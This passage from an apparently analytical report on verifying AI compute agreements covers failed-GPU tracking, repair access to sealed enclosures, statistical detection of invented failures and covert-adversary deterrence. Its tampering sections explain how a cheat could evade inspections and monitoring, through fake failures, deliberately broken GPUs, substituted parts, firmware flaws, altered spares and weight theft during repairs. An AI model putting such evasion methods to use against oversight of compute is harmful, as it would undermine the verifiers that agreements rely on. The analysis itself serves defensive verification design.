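| One GPU | 3,300–9,000 | 165–450 | 0 |
| Four-GPU tray | 13,200–36,000 | 660–1,800 | 495–1,350 |
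| Eight-GPU board | 26,400–72,000 | 1,320–3,600 | 1,155–3,150 |

If whole trays or boards are removed, most of the missing GPUs would need no repair. Separating the healthy ones on site, under supervision, and keeping them as spares would reduce the problem to its size in the first row. The Delta supercomputer had a much lower replacement rate, which Avellar and Grunewald put at about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a 5% gap would be 22 or 23 GPUs, which is still more than 16.

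If 5% of the units removed in a year were missing, a verifier who traced 59 randomly chosen removals would have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing unit. Sampling from all the chips in the installation instead would require tracing roughly 660 to 1,800 for the same chance. A verifier who adopted the proposal by Baker and colleagues should therefore sample failed chips much more heavily than working ones. Sixteen missing chips would be harder to detect, and would require tracing about 17% of all removed units. These figures assume that an inspector can tell a real dead GPU from a copy.

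### Why the maker wants its broken parts back

Destroying every failed GPU on site would protect the guarantee best, but the maker would lose the evidence it needs to study the failures. One of the main aims of NVIDIA's return process is to reproduce each failure and find its root cause, so that the company can improve the current product and later ones. Operators of sealed racks depend on that work more than most operators, because a bad batch could ruin a rack that nobody can open. The verifier may also want the analysis, because it could show whether a GPU failed naturally or somebody broke it on purpose.

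Makers already let some customers keep failed parts for reasons of confidentiality. NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* include a paid option for customers who can't give up certain components because these may still hold sensitive data. Server makers are more protective of GPUs in particular:

- Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024) lets a customer keep a failed GPU and makes the customer responsible for destroying it. It covers one repair per server and no more than 5% of the customer's covered GPUs over the contract, after which every defective GPU has to go back. Dell can also cancel if a customer asks for far more replacements than normal failure rates would explain.
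- HPE's *Keep sensitive data safe* describes a service under which customers may keep failed memory, CPUs and system boards. They must return defective GPUs and any tray or baseboard with GPUs on it. Customers who bought the service before 1 May 2025 may still keep GPU cards.

At the failure rates above, a large operator would use up Dell's 5% allowance in seven to 18 months. Under HPE's rule, destroying even the first failed part on site would breach the contract. Neither company explains its limits, but a returned GPU is presumably worth a lot to whoever refurbishes it.

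### Three places to take a failed GPU apart

| Arrangement | What the maker learns | Main risk to the guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange without return | Logs and test results | A copy goes into the shredder in place of the real GPU | No refurbished parts |
| Supervised repair depot | Nearly everything | Loss or substitution on the way | Guards, transport and a shared laboratory |
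| Analysis on site | Electrical faults, but often not the root cause | The maker's staff and equipment enter the site | Duplicate test equipment |

In an exchange without return, the maker sends a replacement and the operator destroys the old GPU in front of inspectors. The basic contract terms for this exist, because NVIDIA can already waive a return. Without a waiver or a retention service, the operator would pay for every replacement. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, this would cost about $100 million to $280 million a year for 100,000 GPUs, many times the inspectors' wages. That is an upper limit, since the maker might accept a lower fee for parts it doesn't get back.

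A supervised depot could be part of the joint workshop that Harack and colleagues propose. The maker's engineers would examine failed GPUs there while both sides watched, and the depot would either destroy each one or repair it and enter it in the register under a new identity. NVIDIA advertises more than 50 service centres worldwide. Supervising all of them would be a huge job, so the two sides would have to choose one or two and send failed GPUs there in sealed batches. Each batch would be an attractive target, particularly if it included trays with healthy GPUs.

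Analysing failed parts on site avoids having to ship them. NVIDIA already sends engineers to customers' data centres to replace hardware, and its test program needs only a server to run on. Running the program there may be enough to tell a memory fault from a bad connection. But finding out why a memory stack failed can require cutting it open and examining it under an electron microscope, which few data centres are likely to have.

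The best arrangement is probably for the operator to test every failed GPU on site, send the results to the maker and destroy most of the GPUs in front of inspectors. A small random sample would go under escort to a supervised depot. The calculation for missing chips applies here too. A sample of 59 GPUs would have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a given defect that causes 5% of failures. One example may not be enough to explain the defect, so the maker would probably want a few hundred GPUs, and it could ask for particular ones when the test results looked strange. The operator shouldn't choose which GPUs go to the depot, because it could then decide which ones avoid destruction.

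## Is maintenance the easiest opportunity for tampering?

Even if the two sides track failed GPUs carefully, they still have to let a technician into the enclosures the GPUs came from. Petrie and Aarne list this among the problems designers of tamper-evident enclosures should work on. They suggest reducing maintenance or controlling access to the hardware so that nobody can use a repair to disguise tampering. They would also like outsiders to try to defeat the finished design.

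### What an opening offers a cheat

An attacker normally has to defeat the seal to reach a sealed chip, but during a repair the two sides remove it together. The technician has a good reason to be there, carries tools, and brings in at least one part that wasn't in the enclosure before. If the procedure suspends the tamper response, the enclosure won't react to anything the technician does. Afterwards the two sides record a new reference state, which will include anything the technician left inside.

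A repair also provides innocent explanations for possible signs of tampering. If a sealed machine stops responding to the cryptographic challenges that Harack and colleagues propose, the verifier has some reason to suspect tampering, but during a repair everyone expects it to stop responding for an hour or two. If the verifier finds a scratched panel or a small change in power consumption the next day, it is easy to blame on the technician's ordinary work.

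The operator can also start the repair process by claiming that something has failed. Petrie and Aarne note that a company facing random inspections would have to limit any visible tampering to a few devices that it could plausibly report as "lost" or otherwise unavailable. A device under repair is also unavailable, but unlike a lost one, it returns to service.

On the other hand, the verifier knows which enclosure will be open, when and why. Inspectors can watch the technician's hands, compare the open machine with photographs of an untouched one, and return without warning over the next few days. An hour or two is little time for delicate tampering in front of witnesses, particularly when the technician also has to replace a GPU convincingly. A cheat with another way into the enclosure would probably use that instead, because maintenance is the one occasion the verifier is sure to know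 about.

Whether maintenance is the easiest opportunity for tampering depends mostly on who witnesses the repairs. An operator that opens enclosures alone and writes its own log can tamper with all the advantages a repair offers and few of the risks.

### Routes that need no permission

The table compares an authorised repair with the main alternatives. Nobody has measured the chances of detection, so the last column is a judgement.

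| Route | Access needed | Time available | Chips within reach | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised repair | One open enclosure | An hour or two | One enclosure's worth, such as 8 or 72 | Fairly high with trained witnesses, low without them |
| Supply-chain compromise | A design office, factory, warehouse or lorry | Days to years | Up to a whole production run | Low, unless the verifier destroys samples |
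| Secret breach of a sealed enclosure | The machine room, without permission | Until an alarm, a missed challenge or an inspection | One enclosure at a time | Rises with every enclosure |
| Software or firmware flaw | Often only a connection to the machine | Until someone finds and fixes the flaw | Possibly every chip running the same code | Low until someone finds the flaw |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states. It argues that even a state with specialised laboratories couldn't economically alter thousands of chips one by one, whereas a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture would affect the whole production run. The parties may also help make the security hardware, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could use its role in designing an enclosure to introduce a subtle weakness that only it knows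 about. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the supply chain for enclosures and guarantee processors monitored to every party's satisfaction.

Repairs give supply-chain attackers a second chance to tamper with a site's hardware. Once inspectors have checked and sealed the original hardware, most new accelerators arrive as replacements. At the failure rates from Meta's training jobs, replacements would fill 12–30% of a site's accelerator positions within four years. An attacker who could alter the spares wouldn't need the technician's help, and the technician might not know anything was wrong. Inspectors watching the repair would see a normal-looking accelerator being installed. To counter this threat, the verifier should focus on guarding the stock of spares and inspecting samples from it.

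A secret breach is harder to assess. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably get through the best enclosures available now, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four top-rated security devices on sale when they wrote, although researchers did break an older IBM model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the MIRI working paper, notes that a state could test its methods in secret on replicas and use only the reliable ones on a real site. Likewise, a technician could practise tampering during repairs on an identical rack for months before doing it in front of an inspector.

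Exploiting software flaws is the way to tamper with the most chips for the least physical effort. Baker and colleagues expect that verification mechanisms on today's AI chips will probably have design flaws that can't be repaired without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips, though they allow that the existing mechanisms may prove secure enough. As a warning, they cite Intel's SGX, a technology for protecting data from whoever operates the computer, in which researchers have found many vulnerabilities. Petrie and Aarne add that a state that knows of a flaw in the guarantee software might be able to exploit it across all its accelerators. An inspector checking for broken seals would not detect this, because the seals would stay intact.

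The choice of route also depends on who is cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that companies trying to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules will look mostly for weaknesses in software and firmware, and that well-funded criminal groups will attack hardware physically, but selectively. Petrie and Aarne argue that a company would also have to limit its tampering to a small circle of trusted employees, because anyone involved might become a whistleblower, while a state could involve hundreds of specialists in secret.

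Maintenance is probably the easiest way for the operator to gain physical access to a particular chip after the enclosure is sealed. It is a poor way to affect a large number of chips if the operator can exploit a software flaw or has access to the factory.

### Could invented failures hide among real ones?

A site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 272 openings in 30 days at the lower of the failure rates estimated from Meta's jobs. If failures are independent, the total varies from month to month with a standard deviation of

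√272 ≈ 16.

Ten invented failures would raise the expected number of openings in a month to 282, which is well within normal variation. Sixty would raise it to 332, which chance alone would reach in only about one month in 4,000.

Suppose that the verifier investigates every month with more than 305 openings, which is two standard deviations above the average.

| Invented failures in the month | Chance of an investigation |
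|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 30 | 42% |
| 60 | 95% |

Adding up several months makes invented failures slightly easier to detect. Ten a month would add 120 in a year to about 3,300 real ones, and the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 58. The excess would be barely noticeable by the end of the year, and by then the operator would have had 120 extra enclosure openings.

These figures assume that the verifier knows the true failure rate and that the rate is stable. On Meta's RSC-1 cluster, the rate varied sevenfold within a year, and much less variation would make the test unreliable. If the underlying rate typically differed from its average by 20%, the standard deviation of the monthly total would rise from 16 to about 57, and sixty invented failures would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Comparing the site with a similar one wouldn't help much, because RSC-1's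 failure rate was nearly three times that of its sister cluster.

The verifier could instead look for enclosures that need repair suspiciously often. But with eight GPUs in each enclosure, chance alone would cause about 32 of the site's 12,500 enclosures to be opened at least three times in a year. Real clusters also have "lemon" servers that keep failing for no obvious reason. A cheat could open the same few enclosures repeatedly and claim that they were lemons.

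Many cheats wouldn't need to fake a failure, because they could wait for a real one. If any enclosure will do, a large site has 9 to 25 genuine openings a day. The average wait for a genuine failure to open a particular enclosure is 8 to 22 weeks for a 72-GPU rack, and between 17 months and nearly four years for an eight-GPU server. Faking a failure is therefore most useful to someone who wants to open a particular small enclosure soon, and they might need to do it only once.

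### Testing the part that came out

Testing the removed part is a better defence against invented failures. A working GPU that the operator has reported as dead should pass the maker's diagnostic program, which inspectors can run on site before anyone destroys the GPU.

A GPU that passes the test may still have been removed honestly, because some real faults come and go, and operators sometimes blame the wrong part. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of honestly removed GPUs pass. In a normal month, 27 of the 272 would pass, with a standard deviation of about five. Ten invented failures would raise the number to 37, about two standard deviations above normal. Sixty would raise it to 87, far more than chance could plausibly explain.

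Testing also handles an unstable failure rate much better, because the verifier can look at the share of GPUs reported as failed that pass the test, rather than the number. If real failures doubled for a month, the share should stay near 10%. Sixty invented failures on top of 272 real ones would raise it to 26%. The normal share could still shift when an operator changes its diagnostic methods, so the parties would have to measure it for each site and agree on how large an increase justifies an investigation.

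A determined cheat could defeat this test by breaking a healthy GPU before reporting it, so that the test correctly shows a failure. At the H100 price used earlier, breaking sixty a month would cost about $22 million a year, a small sum for a state and less than 1% of the price of the site's accelerators. Examining a random sample of failed GPUs in a laboratory might reveal that the damage was deliberate, but a careful cheat would try to imitate a common fault.

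The operator might also hand over a GPU that failed months ago in place of the healthy one. Inspectors therefore have to check the removed GPU against the physical fingerprint on record before they test it. Destroying failed GPUs promptly would leave the operator with fewer to substitute.

The parties can make invented failures less useful as well as easier to detect. If the enclosure can run with dead parts inside, the verifier doesn't have to agree to an immediate opening, so the operator can't choose when it is opened. If nobody opens a rack until three of its accelerators have failed, an operator who wants to tamper soon may have to invent or cause three failures, each of which leaves an accelerator for inspectors to examine. A claimed coolant leak would still force an urgent opening. Inspectors should be able to confirm a leak by looking, although they couldn't always tell whether the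 operator had caused it.

### A cheat who has to stay hidden

None of these checks is close to perfect, and the MIRI working paper argues that they may not have to be. It borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. If *d* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating, such an adversary is deterred when

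*d* × *C* > *G*.

If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain from tampering, a detection chance above 10% should be enough to deter it. Unlike an openly hostile attacker, which can keep trying after repeated failures, a covert one has to avoid failing even once. If it has to tamper during many repairs, it risks exposure each time.

The verifier can also design the site so that a cheat has to defeat several safeguards at once. The working paper points out that the verifier would notice missing reports if its monitors were switched off, so the cheat would have to make them produce false reports that remained plausible when later checked against other evidence. Similarly, a technician who altered a server during a repair could be caught by the inspector, the cameras, the tests afterwards or the network records from every day that followed.

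Excuses weaken this deterrent. A failed check doesn't come with an explanation, and the working paper lists a stray cosmic ray and a mistake in the checking software as innocent possibilities. If a cheat can persuade everyone that most detections are malfunctions, getting caught costs less. With *q* as the chance that the verifier can make an accusation stick, the condition becomes

*d* × *q* × *C* > *G*.

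In the earlier example, if the cheat could explain away four out of five detections, the chance of detection would need to be above 50% instead of 10%. The extra term, *q*, is an inference from the working paper's argument. Repairs lower *q* because they make detections particularly easy to explain away: something in the enclosure recently broke, and somebody has been working on it.

Treating every anomaly as cheating isn't a solution either. The working paper warns that false accusations would quickly destroy an agreement, and cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence. The verifier needs records good enough to tell the explanations apart. For a repair, that means error logs from before the enclosure was opened, video of the work, test results for the removed part, and a full set of measurements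 afterwards.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reaches a similar conclusion about how secure the hardware has to be. It argues that the hardware should provide tamper-evident assurance, on the model of the IAEA, but doesn't have to be absolutely tamper-proof. For companies and criminal groups, bypassing the protection should be more expensive than obeying the rules. For states, an attack should leave evidence that can be found later through inspections, cross-sections of sampled chips or inconsistencies in a chip register.

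The IAEA comparison is weakest for replacement parts, because inspectors can't remeasure a chip as they can nuclear material. An altered circuit board or a hole in an enclosure wall would probably leave the kind of evidence this standard requires, but a replacement GPU altered at the factory might leave none. The standard is therefore reasonable for technicians' repair work but isn't enough for the parts they install.

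Deterrence also fails against a state that has decided to break the agreement openly. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such a state might put thousands of experts to work on disabling the guarantees. Repairs would give it only a small head start. With 9 to 25 openings a day lasting two hours each, one or two enclosures would be open at any moment on average, provided that each permission covers only one enclosure and soon expires. The state would still have to break into all the others while their tamper responses were active.

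### How often has anyone abused repair access?

Web searches found no published count of repair visits used to tamper with payment terminals, nuclear safeguards or data centres, and no confirmed case involving a sealed AI accelerator. Without such a count, we can't compare how often tampering happens during repairs with how often other kinds of tampering happen.

The card industry's rules on checking repairers and the IAEA's rules on handling seals show that both took the risk seriously, but an organisation can write such rules after a single incident, or because someone thought one could happen.

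The nearest data-centre case is the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme, which relied on non-working copies of servers rather than tampering during a repair.

Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as one of the largest known examples of a company cheating a technical test. Dozens of employees were involved in modifications that let cars pass when they should have failed. The case has little to do with repair, but it shows that an organisation that controls a product's design may not need to tamper with individual units later.

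The lack of known cases of tampering during repairs is weak evidence that repair access is safe. Successful tampering stays secret, companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts, and hardly any sealed AI enclosures exist yet.

### One machine or thousands

How much repairs matter depends mostly on how many machines the cheat has to alter. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing sensitive data might require compromising only one device, while evading a licensing scheme might require altering thousands or millions of accelerators.

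Maintenance may well be the easiest physical opportunity for theft. Technicians at a large site open enclosures for genuine repairs every day, so a thief wouldn't have to fake a failure. Altering one machine could be enough to copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It could also expose other machines. In one encryption scheme that Petrie and Aarne propose, each machine uses a single key for everything it sends to a group of others, so a compromised recipient could read the sender's messages and impersonate it.

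But the operator normally owns the secrets, so in this case it is the likely victim. It has to worry about outsiders, rogue employees, the chip maker's technicians and the verifier's inspectors, so it has a strong reason to supervise every opening of the enclosure. This makes repair safer than if only the verifier cared. The operator should have every repair watched, because random checks afterwards would probably miss a single altered machine.

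Under a compute limit, the operator is the party likely to cheat. To divert 10,000 GPUs in eight-GPU enclosures, it would have to alter 1,250 enclosures. If it relied on genuine repairs alone, at the lower failure rate, it would have to tamper at every opening for nearly five months, often in front of inspectors. Inventing failures would speed this up, but the operator would then have to explain hundreds of working or deliberately broken GPUs. A software flaw or an altered production run would be a far more attractive route.

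Rack-sized enclosures make mass tampering through repairs more practical. The same 10,000 GPUs would fit in 139 racks, and technicians would open enclosures 139 times in about 15 days. If a technician had to alter each of a rack's 72 GPUs separately, a two-hour repair would allow only 100 seconds for each. But if a single guarantee processor controlled the whole rack, one alteration might free all 72 from its control. A verifier worried about repairs should therefore insist that only a few GPUs share each guarantee processor.
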